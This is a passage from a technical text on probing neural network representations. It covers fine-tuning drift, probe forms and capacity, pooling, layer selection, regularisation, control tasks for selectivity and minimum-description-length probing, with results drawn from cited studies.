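The more serious problem for an evaluator may be that fine-tuning succeeds whether or not the original features were good. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities. The models differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the order of the data. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. Each tuning example used four cities from the Americas or four from the rest of the world, and the main test mixed the two groups.

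The median model reached 89% on new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning. On mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although all the models had finished pretraining with nearly the same loss. Models with poor internal maps had learned the fine-tuning task by reshaping those maps. Most of these models would have looked about equally good if tested only on that task.

To expose the difference, Yang and Park added a penalty to the training loss, proportional to

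‖h(x; θ′) − h(x; θ)‖²

Here h(x; θ) is the representation at the fifth layer for a recent copy of the weights, and θ′ are the weights being trained. With this constraint, accuracy on the type of question used for fine-tuning varied more across models, from 10% to 86%. It also predicted accuracy on mixed questions better than before, with the correlation rising from 0.51 to 0.67. Models with good maps could still learn the task, but most of the others could not.

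They also showed that the representation was the cause. Training two poor models to match a good model's fifth-layer vectors raised their accuracy on mixed questions to 27% and 28%, whereas training them to match its outputs left them at the floor. Matching the vectors also raised accuracy on two-step questions from 22% to 40% in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Nobody has yet shown that the penalty separates good from poor features in a large language model. Its strength also needs tuning, because too strong a penalty also stops good models from learning.

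Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, reached a similar conclusion with eleven existing language models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took relations the models had learned in pretraining, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label. European places might get "crab" and Asian ones "zebra". They then fine-tuned the models on some of the places and tested whether they gave the right label for the others, such as "crab" for Munich.

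Every model learned its training examples perfectly, so training accuracy reveals little about the original representation. Models did better on new examples of a relation when a linear probe had read the original relation more accurately from the frozen model. Across 70 relations, the correlation within each model was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model could recall the original facts, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and the number of subjects and answers.

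### How much depends on the training method

*Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at the same four learning rates. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, correctly classified 60% of the images in a standard test without any examples. After fine-tuning on pet photographs, its average score on that test was 9% with full fine-tuning and 58% with LoRA. The average overstates LoRA's advantage, because at the lowest learning rate the model learned too little to change its features much, and it scored only 19% on pets. At the highest rate, however, LoRA scored 92% on pets and 52% on the general test.

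Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own outputs, often changes representations less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy examples. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared tuned models with their originals on random Wikipedia paragraphs. The similarity of their neighbourhood structure, where 1 means identical, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised tuning, with comparable performance on the task. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that supervised tuning shifted and compressed several directions related to alignment, while reinforcement learning on checkable answers largely preserved them. An evaluator should still measure the drift each time, since a small amount of training with either method may change little.

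### Probes trained with adapters

Some detectors combine a probe with fine-tuning. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains linear probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet produced the training labels by checking the entities in other models' answers with web search. A second version also trains LoRA adapters in all the layers before the probe, so that the model's activations can change to suit the probe.

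Their measure was AUC, the chance that an invented entity scores higher than a genuine one. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Test | Linear probe on the frozen model | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The gain was about 0.03 to 0.04 on everything except mathematics, where the adapters lowered the share of errors caught from 69% to 65% at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

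Since the adapters sit inside the model that writes the answers, they can change what it writes. Obeso and colleagues limited this with a second term in the loss:

L = (1 − λ) L_probe + λ L_reg

The regularisation term, L_reg, was either the ordinary loss for predicting text or the KL divergence between the adapted model's next-token probabilities and the original's. The paper recommends the KL version. On Llama-3.1-8B with λ = 0.5, the divergence was only 0.0046, and a judge model preferred the adapted model's answers 52.8% of the time. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, held up at 71.2%. The detector's AUC was 0.890, against 0.854 for the linear probe. Without regularisation, the model's behaviour changed substantially. Some lightly regularised models expressed uncertainty more often, so training the detector had changed the behaviour it was meant to detect.

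The KL term constrains the model's outputs but not its activations. In the XOR example, adapters could compute the product ab and make it available to a linear probe without changing the model's text. The higher score is therefore no evidence that the original model had the information in linear form. Someone describing the original model should report the linear probe's score on the frozen model and treat the adapters' gain as a separate result.

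These detectors also worked on text written by other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC. A company could therefore leave the original model unchanged and run the adapted copy on the original's text, though this would require a second pass over that text.

### Checking for drift

To measure how much fine-tuning has changed a model, the evaluator runs the original and tuned versions on the same inputs and compares their vectors at the same layers and positions. The inputs should include unrelated text as well as examples of the task. *PRISM* (2026) compared three language models before and after an intermediate stage of training. The largest changes appeared on mathematics problems in one model and on ordinary web text in another, so testing on only one kind of text could have missed them. The amount of change also varies by layer. *SliceFine* (2025) found that on some tasks the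 changes grew mainly in the upper layers as the tuning method gained capacity.

A common summary is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) used to follow a model through fine-tuning. Let X and Y hold the two models' vectors, one row per input, after subtracting each column's mean. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the inputs have the same arrangement relative to one another. Rotating the whole space leaves CKA at 1, yet a probe trained before the rotation could fail completely. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) therefore treats the cosine similarity between each input's two vectors as a complement to CKA. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a simpler measure, the distance between the two models' average vectors,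 but opposite movements cancel out in an average.

| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Changes in how inputs relate to one another | A rotation of the whole space |
| Cosine similarity for each input | Changes in a vector's direction | Changes in its length |
| Distance between average vectors | A shift common to all inputs | Movements that cancel out |
| Distance between two class averages, tuned divided by original | Classes moving closer together or further apart | A change in direction, or in the spread within each class |

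None of these shows whether the property under test is still readable. The smallest drift is also not always best. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), the model that performed best had drifted a moderate distance from the original model.

A direct test is to apply a probe trained on the original model to the fine-tuned one. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the change in AUC was only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation did not predict the loss of accuracy. In the models trained on reasoning, directions for 38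 unrelated labels had rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

Tsatsos also trained a fresh probe on each tuned successor, using the same prompts and layer, which helps interpret a failure. If the old probe fails on the tuned model and a fresh one succeeds, the property is still readable but the model now encodes it differently. If both fail, tuning may have removed the property or put it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. If a probe fails on the original model but a fresh one succeeds on the tuned model, tuning made the property readable.

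## Choosing the form and size of the probe

An evaluator who keeps the model frozen still has to choose the probe's formula, the layer it reads, how it combines the vectors of many tokens, the penalty on its weights, and a procedure for selecting among these settings. Any of these choices can give the probe more capacity.

For a representation of 4,096 activations and a property with 10 classes, the common forms have these sizes:

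| Probe | How it scores an input | Numbers fitted or stored |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | Distance from h to each class's average vector | 40,960 |
| Nearest neighbours | Vote among the closest of 10,000 stored examples | 40,960,000 |
| Linear | Wh + c | 40,970 |
| Low-rank linear, rank 2 | A(Bh) + c | 8,222 |
| Attentive, one query | Wy + c, where y is a learned weighted average of many vectors | 45,066 |
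| Attentive, 32 queries and a value matrix | The same, with 32 averages of transformed vectors | 16,949,258 |
| Small network, 256 hidden units | W₂ max(0, W₁h + b) + c | 1,051,402 |
| Transformer block | Attention among all the vectors, a hidden layer, then a linear step | about 201 million |

### From class means to a transformer block

A class-means probe computes the mean vector μ_k of each class k and assigns a new vector h to the class with the nearest mean. The squared distance from h to μ_k is ‖h‖² − 2μ_k·h + ‖μ_k‖². The first term is the same for every class, so the probe picks the class with the largest μ_k·h − ½‖μ_k‖². The probe is therefore linear, and its weights are the class means. With two classes, its direction is the difference of the means, μ₁ − μ₀. It needs no tuning, which makes it a good choice when labels are scarce.

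A difference-of-means probe ignores how much each coordinate varies within a class. Suppose the label is −1 or +1, the first coordinate equals the label exactly, and the second equals the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. The class means differ by 2 in each coordinate, so the probe weights both equally and gets only 58% of its predictions right. A trained linear probe can give the noisy coordinate zero weight and get every prediction right.

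A nearest-neighbour probe needs no training. The evaluator stores the labelled vectors, finds the k closest to a new one and assigns the most common label among them. This method can follow curved boundaries, and it solves the XOR problem because the examples around each corner share a label. With k = 1 it also reproduces every training label, even random ones, so a probe can have high capacity without any fitted weights. It often scores lower than a linear probe, though, because it counts every coordinate equally, so irrelevant variation can determine which examples are close. It is a useful quick check of whether the classes form clusters.

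A linear probe learns which directions in the activations to use and which to ignore. Its successes are informative because it cannot combine features the way XOR requires. But it can still memorise labels. A probe that reads 4,096 activations can fit any assignment of two labels to 4,097 training examples, unless their activation vectors all lie in one hyperplane. Perfect accuracy on a few thousand training examples is therefore not evidence that the model encodes the label.

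A low-rank linear probe is more restricted because it first reduces h to r numbers and computes every class score from those. At rank 1, all ten scores depend on a single number, so each class must occupy one interval along a line. That might suit an ordered property such as a word's position in the sentence, but not ten unrelated topics. Raising r one step at a time shows how many directions the probe needs.

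An attentive probe reads many vectors h₁, …, h_N instead of one. It learns a query u, gives each vector the weight

a_i = exp(u·h_i) / Σ_j exp(u·h_j)

and passes the weighted average y = Σ a_i h_i to a linear classifier. It can find a property that appears in a few tokens, wherever they are. Larger versions use several queries and a value matrix, which transforms the vectors before averaging them.

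A small network adds a hidden layer, so it can compute new features from the ones the model supplies. An evaluator who uses one should have a reason to think the property combines features in this way. A transformer block also lets the vectors exchange information before the final step, which is close to giving the model an extra layer. It suits someone who wants to know whether information is present at all, or what a layer of the same design could extract, but its success is weak evidence that the model had already worked out the property.

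### Pooling many vectors into one

Most probes in the table need one vector per input, but a language model computes one per token, and most current image models compute one per patch, a small square of the picture. The evaluator therefore has to pool them, or reduce them to a single vector. In a left-to-right language model, the last token's vector is a natural choice, because no other vector depends on the whole text. Many image models have an extra summary vector, called CLS, that the probe can use. The other common choice is to average all the vectors.

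Averaging over patches can hide a local signal. Suppose one patch out of 196 carries a signal of size s, and every patch carries independent noise of size σ. The average has a signal of s/196 and noise of σ/14, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 14 times lower than that patch's.

The right choice of pooling differs between models. Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, trained linear probes on ImageNet, a standard test with photographs in 1,000 categories. For a small version of DINO, which learns to give matching summary vectors to different views of a picture, the probe scored 76.1% on the CLS vector and 62.4% on the average of the patch vectors. For a larger MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches, the corresponding scores were 67.2% and 66.1%, so neither kind of pooling brought MAE up to DINO's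 76.1%.

A linear probe on one pooled vector can undervalue models like MAE, whose information is spread over the patches. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) measured this on ImageNet with an attentive probe of 32 queries. These are its results for three models of the same size, where SimMIM is another model that learns by reconstructing hidden patches:

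| Model | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 46.1% | 67.7% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| SimMIM | 15.1% | 51.5% | 65.1% | 83.8% |
| DINO | 76.1% | 77.3% | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| Trained weights | none | 0.8 million | 1.4 million | 87 million |

The attentive probe added 7.9 points for MAE and 13.6 for SimMIM, but only 0.5 for DINO. It also reversed the order of CLIP and CAPI, a model trained on hidden patches. CLIP led 82.3% to 81.5% with linear probes but trailed 83.4% to 83.6% with attentive ones. The fine-tuned scores come from each model's original paper, which used its own training recipe, so small differences in that column mean little.

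Extra weights explain only part of the gain; choosing which parts of the image to attend to evidently mattered more than the probe's size. On MAE, a probe with a single query and no value matrix added only 768 weights but scored 71.7%, compared with 66.7% for plain averaging. A version with 48 queries and a much smaller output scored 70.3% with about 200,000 weights, roughly a quarter as many as the linear probe.

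Another of the study's comparisons shows that a score also depends on how easily the probe trains. Adding a value matrix to plain averaging raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.0%, even though a matrix followed by a linear classifier is still a linear function of the average. The larger probe could compute nothing new, so the improvement must have come from easier training.

How much larger an attentive probe is than a linear probe depends on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the classifier makes up more than half of the attentive probe's 1.4 million weights. With 10 classes and 4,096 activations, most of the weights are in the value matrix, and the attentive probe has over 400 times as many weights as a linear probe. Reducing the value matrix's output to 512 numbers lowers the total to 2.2 million. Evaluators of language models should probably start with one query and no value matrix.

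With few labels, an attentive probe can do better or worse than a linear one, depending on the property being measured. Lowe and colleagues tested both on a set of tasks with 1,000 labelled images each, using an attentive probe with a hidden layer. For iBOT, a large model related to DINO, the attentive probe averaged 56.4% on natural photographs, against 68.8% for a linear probe on the CLS vector. On tasks that involve counting or judging positions, the attentive probe averaged 56.9%, against 37.6% for the linear probe.

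### Choosing the layer

An evaluator who wants to know what a particular component could read should probe the layer that feeds it. Otherwise, evaluators usually train a probe at every layer and report the results for each, or let the probe learn a weighted sum of layers. *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues, 2023) used the weighted sum, giving each layer's vectors R_i a positive weight W_i, with the weights adding up to 1, and passing Σ W_i R_i to the probe. This adds only one number per layer, but it gives the probe access to every layer.

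The layers a probe used depended on its form. In recognising a speaker's emotion, a linear probe on time-averaged vectors relied on a single late layer. A larger network, which could use the order of sounds, spread its weights over many layers, and on one model it mainly used the first two. Zaiem and colleagues suggest that the linear probe detected the words and the larger one the tone of voice.

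They then swapped the layer weights between the two probes and froze them. These are the average accuracies over four models:

| Layer weights | Linear probe | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Learned with the linear probe | 67.5% | 68.6% |
| Learned with the larger network | 67.5% | 73.4% |

The larger network outperformed the linear probe by about six points. It gained about one point on the layers the linear probe used, and nearly five from layers that the linear probe could not use even when given them. A layer that a linear probe can extract little from may therefore be the best one for another probe, so an evaluator who enlarges the probe should repeat the layer comparison.

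### Regularisation and a separate split for selection

The most common penalty for a linear probe is on the squared size of its weights. Ridge regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, minimises

Σ (y − w·h − c)² + α‖w‖²

A larger α gives a simpler probe. If λ_i measures how much the training vectors vary along their i-th main direction, the penalty multiplies the fitted weight in that direction by λ_i/(λ_i + α). The sum of these factors is the probe's effective number of weights. If 100 directions have λ = 1,000, the other 3,996 have λ = 1, and α is 100, the effective number is about 130 instead of 4,096. The penalty mostly shrinks the weights in directions with little variation, which usually helps, but it can also hide a real signal in one of them.

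In *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) chose α from a grid of values from 0.001 to 1,000,000. They used five-fold cross-validation, holding out each fifth of the training data in turn and keeping the value that gave the best predictions on the held-out parts. They did not use the final test data to choose α.

Choosing a probe on one split and reporting its accuracy on another matters because searching over many probes is a form of capacity. Suppose 32 layers each have a true accuracy of 70% and are tested on 1,000 examples. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 73% by luck. With 25 settings per layer, the best of 800 scores would be nearly 75%. Real scores on the same examples rise and fall together, so the inflation is usually smaller, but using separate splits avoids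 it altogether.

Lowe and colleagues did both. On ImageNet, they trained each probe with 25 settings and reported the best score on the 50,000 validation images. With that many images, luck could add only about 0.4 points to the score. On the tasks with 1,000 labels, they compared 121 settings by training on 800 examples and selecting on the other 200. They then retrained on all 1,000 before using the test set.

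Choosing the best probe for each representation can also make scores hard to compare across models. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) tried seven classifiers on each representation, including logistic regression, small networks and random forests, and reported the test accuracy of whichever did best on a development split. Selecting on the development split avoids inflating the test score, but the best classifier may be linear for one model and a random forest for another, so the scores do not show how well the same type of probe works on each model.

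The same study used probe scores to predict how well 25 language models would do after fine-tuning. Three scores cut the prediction error by 42% to 81% compared with random features. Zhu and colleagues found those three by searching through combinations of scores from seven probing tasks at 12 layers, which allow 95,284 sets of three. Twenty of the 25 models were deliberately damaged copies of four of the others. With so few models, some sets would fit well by chance, so the result justifies testing the idea on new models but not yet replacing fine-tuning with three probes.

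### When the label is the problem

The Othello experiments show how a linear probe can fail to recover information that the model represents linearly. In *Emergent World Representations*, the probes classified each square of the board as black, white or empty. On the trained network, a probe with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7%, while the error rate of linear probes stayed above 20%.

Averaged over a full game, a little more than half the squares are filled. A probe that could detect only which squares were empty, and assigned disc colours at random, would be wrong about 27% of the time. The linear probes therefore did only slightly better than chance on colour.

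Linear probes failed at first because the discs were labelled by colour, which is an XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. They succeeded once Nanda and colleagues relabelled the discs as "mine" and "theirs".

An evaluator can look for this problem without guessing the right label. The black discs are "mine" when Black is to move and "theirs" when White is. Linear colour probes trained separately on these two sets of positions should therefore both succeed, but with opposite directions. More generally, if a linear probe fails on the full dataset but succeeds within subgroups, the label probably mixes a feature of the model with whatever defines the subgroups.

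Relabelling does not always remove the need for a larger probe. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, trained a language model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text gave the grid before and after each program but not the states in between. They then used probes to read, after each step, the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock. On all four of their tests, a linear probe scored lowest and a probe with two hidden layers had the highest raw accuracy.

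They also repeated each test with the meanings of the robot's actions shuffled, for example with "turn right" moving it left, and subtracted that accuracy to remove the probe's own contribution. After this subtraction, the two-layer network led on only two of the four tests. The raw scores had also ranked the tests in the wrong order. The two-layer network's raw accuracy was about 58% for program lengths whose results the model had never seen in training and 51% for familiar lengths, but after the subtraction the figures were 7 and 15 points, respectively. The larger probe did find more, but its raw score was a poor measure of how much the model had contributed.

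### Rankings that change with the probe

People often use probes to decide which of several models has the best representations. Zaiem and colleagues tested how far such rankings depend on the probe. They froze nine speech models and ran seven tasks, first with the usual probes or close equivalents and then with replacements taken from the research on each task. A rank correlation of 1 means that both probes put the models in the same order:

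| Task | Usual probe | Replacement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing audiobooks | 40 million weights | 11 million | 0.97 |
| Transcribing English conversation | 40 million | 32 million | 0.56 |
| Transcribing Welsh | 40 million | 2 million | 0.62 |
| Transcribing Basque | 40 million | 2 million | 0.15 |
| Checking a speaker's identity | 7 million | 9 million | 0.75 |
| Recognising a request's topic | Linear | 42 million | 0.66 |
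| Recognising emotion | Linear | 7 million | 0.34 |

Only the audiobook ranking was stable, perhaps because the models' developers had used the same recordings for pretraining and benchmarking. Correlations across nine models are rough, but some of the reversals were large. On emotion, HuBERT Base rose from fourth place to first, with 78.2%. The large version of each model beat the base version under the linear probe, but three of the four pairs reversed under the larger probe. A ranking based on the linear probe would have favoured bigger models than the task needed.

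Zaiem and colleagues argue that benchmarks should therefore use larger probes, because these score higher, add little to the total resources needed to run the system and, on speaker identity, also did better on recordings from another dataset. This is persuasive for someone building a product, but one of their controls is evidence against using larger probes to describe a model. They gave the same probes a plain spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies that involves no trained model. On emotion, the larger probe raised accuracy on spectrograms from 48.5% to 65.7%, and on the models' representations from 67.7% to 73.0% on average. The models' lead over the spectrogram shrank from 19 points to 7, so more of the accuracy came from the larger probe itself.

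Fine-tuning can produce yet another order. Lowe and colleagues compared five image models under a single protocol. All five learn by predicting hidden parts of a picture, and Bootleg is their own. These are the ImageNet results for the medium size:

| Model | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Fine-tuned on 1% of labels | Fine-tuned on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootleg | 76.7% | 79.2% | 70.5% | 83.9% |
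| MAE | 67.2% | 76.0% | 55.9% | 82.7% |
| I-JEPA | 67.0% | 72.4% | 61.9% | 82.7% |
| CrossMAE | 65.5% | 75.6% | 52.3% | 82.9% |
| data2vec 2.0 | 62.2% | 73.7% | 58.9% | 83.3% |

Bootleg came first every time, but data2vec moved from last under the linear probe to second after full fine-tuning. I-JEPA was last with attentive probes but second when fine-tuned on 1% of the labels. Full fine-tuning also narrowed the range of the five scores from 14.5 points under the linear probe to 1.2, as one would expect if enough training can repair poor features.

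Fine-tuning can also fail for reasons unrelated to the representation. The large version of data2vec scored 0.1% after full fine-tuning, which is chance level with 1,000 categories, because training collapsed at the learning rate Lowe and colleagues used. Its attentive-probe score was 80.0%, the second best of the five. A fine-tuned ranking is right for choosing a model to train further, but it is a poor substitute for a frozen comparison for measuring what the models already represent.

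### When a larger probe does not help

If a linear probe fails, researchers can train a larger one to test whether the probe's form caused the failure. Yao and colleagues did this with TC-Bench, a dataset of satellite images of tropical cyclones. They trained probes on frozen image models to predict the air pressure at a storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Linear probes on every model made larger errors on intense storms (below 980 hectopascals) than on moderate ones.

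They then tried two larger probes on DINOv3, the model that had done best with linear probes. Errors are in units of the standard deviation of pressure, so always guessing the average would score about 1:

| Probe on DINOv3 | Moderate storms | Intense storms |
|---|---|---|
| Network with two layers | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Small transformer | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The transformer was better on moderate storms but no better on intense ones, so the extra capacity did not remove the gap. This rules out the explanation that pressure was equally readable in both groups and the gap arose only because the probe was linear. Averaging the patches instead of using the CLS vector did not remove the gap either, so pooling is an unlikely cause.

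Yao and colleagues also trained a modest network from scratch on the pixels. Its average error on intense storms was 0.4, lower than that of either probe, so the images contained a usable signal that the probes could not recover from DINOv3's vectors. In those vectors, intense storms lay closer together and varied along fewer directions.

The gap between moderate and intense storms is weaker evidence than the comparison with pixels. Pressure in the dataset ranges from 872 to 980 hectopascals for intense storms but only from 980 to 1,024 for moderate ones, so errors measured on one scale would tend to be larger for intense storms under any model. Two failed probes also don't prove that the information is missing, since a bigger probe or more examples of strong storms might find it. Yao and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Their result supports the narrower claim that the pressure of intense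 storms is hard for several kinds of probe to read from these vectors.

### A default procedure

Unless the question calls for something else, the evaluator should start with a regularised linear probe on one vector per input and train a class-means probe alongside it. A large gap between the two suggests that variation unrelated to the label is obscuring the useful direction. If the linear probe fails, the evaluator should check the label, as in Othello, before adding capacity, and then enlarge the probe one step at a time, recording the reason for each step and keeping everything else the same.

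| Reason to enlarge the probe | Next step | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| A few tokens or patches may carry the signal | One attention query, without a value matrix | Layer, labels and final classifier |
| Several layers may each carry part of it | A learned weighted sum of layers | Form of the probe and pooling |
| The property may combine features, as XOR does | One small hidden layer, then a wider one | Layer and pooling |
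| The question is only whether the information is present | A transformer block | Labels and test data |

The evaluator should report the score at every step, including those that failed, with the number of labels and the number of settings tried. Scores at the same steps on a control task, which the next section explains, show how much of each rise the probe could have produced by memorising. If accuracy is already high at the linear step and then stays flat, the evaluator can say that a linear probe reads the property. If accuracy jumps only when the probe gains 256 hidden units, the evaluator has shown that a network of that size can compute the property from layer 20 with 10,000 labels.

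## Testing whether the probe learned the task itself

When adding hidden units to a probe sharply raises its accuracy, the gain might come from structure in the model's vectors, or only from the larger probe's ability to memorise. To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang trained the same probe again on randomly assigned labels, which they called a control task. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this comparison as a way to distinguish a property of the model from the probe's own ability to learn the task.

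### Building a control task

For part-of-speech tagging, the evaluator builds the control task like this:

1. List every distinct word in the text. Each distinct word is a type, and each occurrence of it is a token.
2. Draw one tag at random for each type, using the frequencies that the tags have in the real data.
3. Give every token the tag of its type, whatever the context. If "run" draws "adverb", it is an adverb in both "a long run" and "they run".
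4. Train a new probe of the same form, with the same settings, on the same vectors and these labels.
5. Test both probes on new sentences and subtract the control accuracy from the real accuracy.

Drawing one random label per word type makes the control task learnable, because a probe that can identify a word from its vector can reproduce the label it saw in training. If every token had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels in new sentences better than chance, so large and small probes would score equally badly. The highest possible control accuracy is the share of test tokens whose types appeared in the training data, plus correct guesses on the rest.

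### Choosing a probe by selectivity

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo, using newspaper text with about 950,000 training words and 45 tags. These are their main results for tagging:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
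| The same with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Suppose an evaluator decides in advance to accept any probe within half a point of the best accuracy, then choose the most selective of those. All five probes qualify, so the evaluator picks the rank-10 linear probe. If the evaluator had good reason to expect tags to depend on combinations of features, they would choose between the networks instead. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers accuracy by 0.1 points and raises selectivity by 12.1 points. The development set has roughly 40,000 words, so 0.1 points is about 40 words, which is little more than sampling error.

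The accuracy requirement is necessary because an inaccurate probe can still be very selective. For example, a probe that scored 60% on the real task and 20% on the control would have a selectivity of 40. The linear probe's control score measures only how well it can do when memorising is the only method available, so it doesn't mean that memorising supplied 71.2 of the probe's 97.2 points on the real task.

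The results also show why counting weights is a poor way to measure capacity. When restricted to 10 dimensions, the linear probe and the network have about 10,700 weights each, but the network memorised far more of the control labels. It even memorised more than the unrestricted linear probe, which has about 46,000 weights.

On tagging, using a smaller hidden layer, training on fewer sentences, and penalising the squared weights each made networks more selective with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, and early stopping did not reliably help. Evaluators often use both to stop a probe from fitting quirks of its training examples. But a word has the same control label in every sentence, so a probe that memorises the label can also use it in new sentences. A method that improves performance on new sentences therefore need not discourage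 this kind of memorising.

The best restriction depends on the task. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word type always pointed to the same target, which was either itself or the first or last word of the sentence. A network with 1,000 hidden units scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. On this task, training on fewer sentences lowered accuracy a lot, while early stopping made the networks more selective. Dropout raised selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 for a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words by multiplying their coordinates. An evaluator therefore has to run the control again for each new task.

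### When two layers change places

Researchers had found that probes tag words slightly better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang ran the control task on both layers, and on an untrained network that combined ELMo's word vectors using random weights:

| Representation | Linear probe, real | Linear probe, control | Selectivity | Network, real | Network, selectivity |
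|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

A linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify individual words more easily from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that it uses the words' identities to assign tags. Layer 1's small lead in accuracy may therefore reflect easier access to the words instead of a better representation of grammar.

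This explanation is plausible, but the reversal does not establish that layer 2 represents parts of speech better. Layer 2's selectivity is higher only because its control accuracy is lower. A layer that lost information about word identity and gained none about grammar could also become more selective, as long as its accuracy on the real task fell less than its control accuracy. The reversal also disappeared with a bilinear probe for grammatical links, where selectivity was 6.7 for layer 1 and 6.2 for layer 2.

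### Counting the labels a probe needs

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score called codelength that accounts for this difference. They imagined a sender who has the vectors and their labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The codelength is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels.

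If both parties share a probe that gives the correct label a probability q, sending that label costs −log₂ q bits. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, 0.5 costs 1 bit, and 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. The receiver does not start with a trained probe, so the code has to pay for one somehow. In the *online code*, both parties train identical probes on the labels sent so far. With the 950,028 training words from Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the procedure runs as follows:

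| Block | Labels the probe has trained on | Labels to send next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 950, at log₂ 45 = 5.49 bits each |
| 2 | 950 | 950 |
| 3 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 4 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| 5 to 10 | About twice as many each time | About as many as the probe has trained on |
| 11 | 475,014 | 475,014 |

Let K be the number of possible labels, n₁ to n_S the running totals at the end of each block, and qᵢ the probe trained on the first nᵢ labels. The total codelength is

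L = n₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ qᵢ(yⱼ | hⱼ)

Here i runs from 1 to S − 1, and j runs over the labels in the next block, from nᵢ + 1 to nᵢ₊₁. Every probe predicts labels it has not trained on. A probe that learns quickly encodes the later blocks in few bits, but one that needs half a million labels to become accurate will already have used many bits to encode most of them.

Voita and Titov used a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a setting with very low selectivity. Their kilobits contain 1,024 bits:

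| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Codelength, real | Codelength, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

Sending the labels without any probe would take 5,095 kilobits. At layer 1, the real tags took about 0.10 bits each and the control tags 0.56, so the control code was more than five times as long, even though the accuracies differed by less than six points.

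The difference between accuracy and code length is clearest at layer 0. Its vectors identify each word but carry no context, so a probe can learn the made-up control labels well but cannot tell a noun "run" from a verb "run". Accuracy therefore makes the control labels look better represented than the real ones. The code for the control labels was still much longer, because the probe had to see each word's label before it could predict it.

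Voita and Titov also used a *variational code*, in which the sender transmits the probe as well as the labels. The two parties agree in advance on a probability distribution α over the probe's weights w, and training finds a new distribution β that minimises

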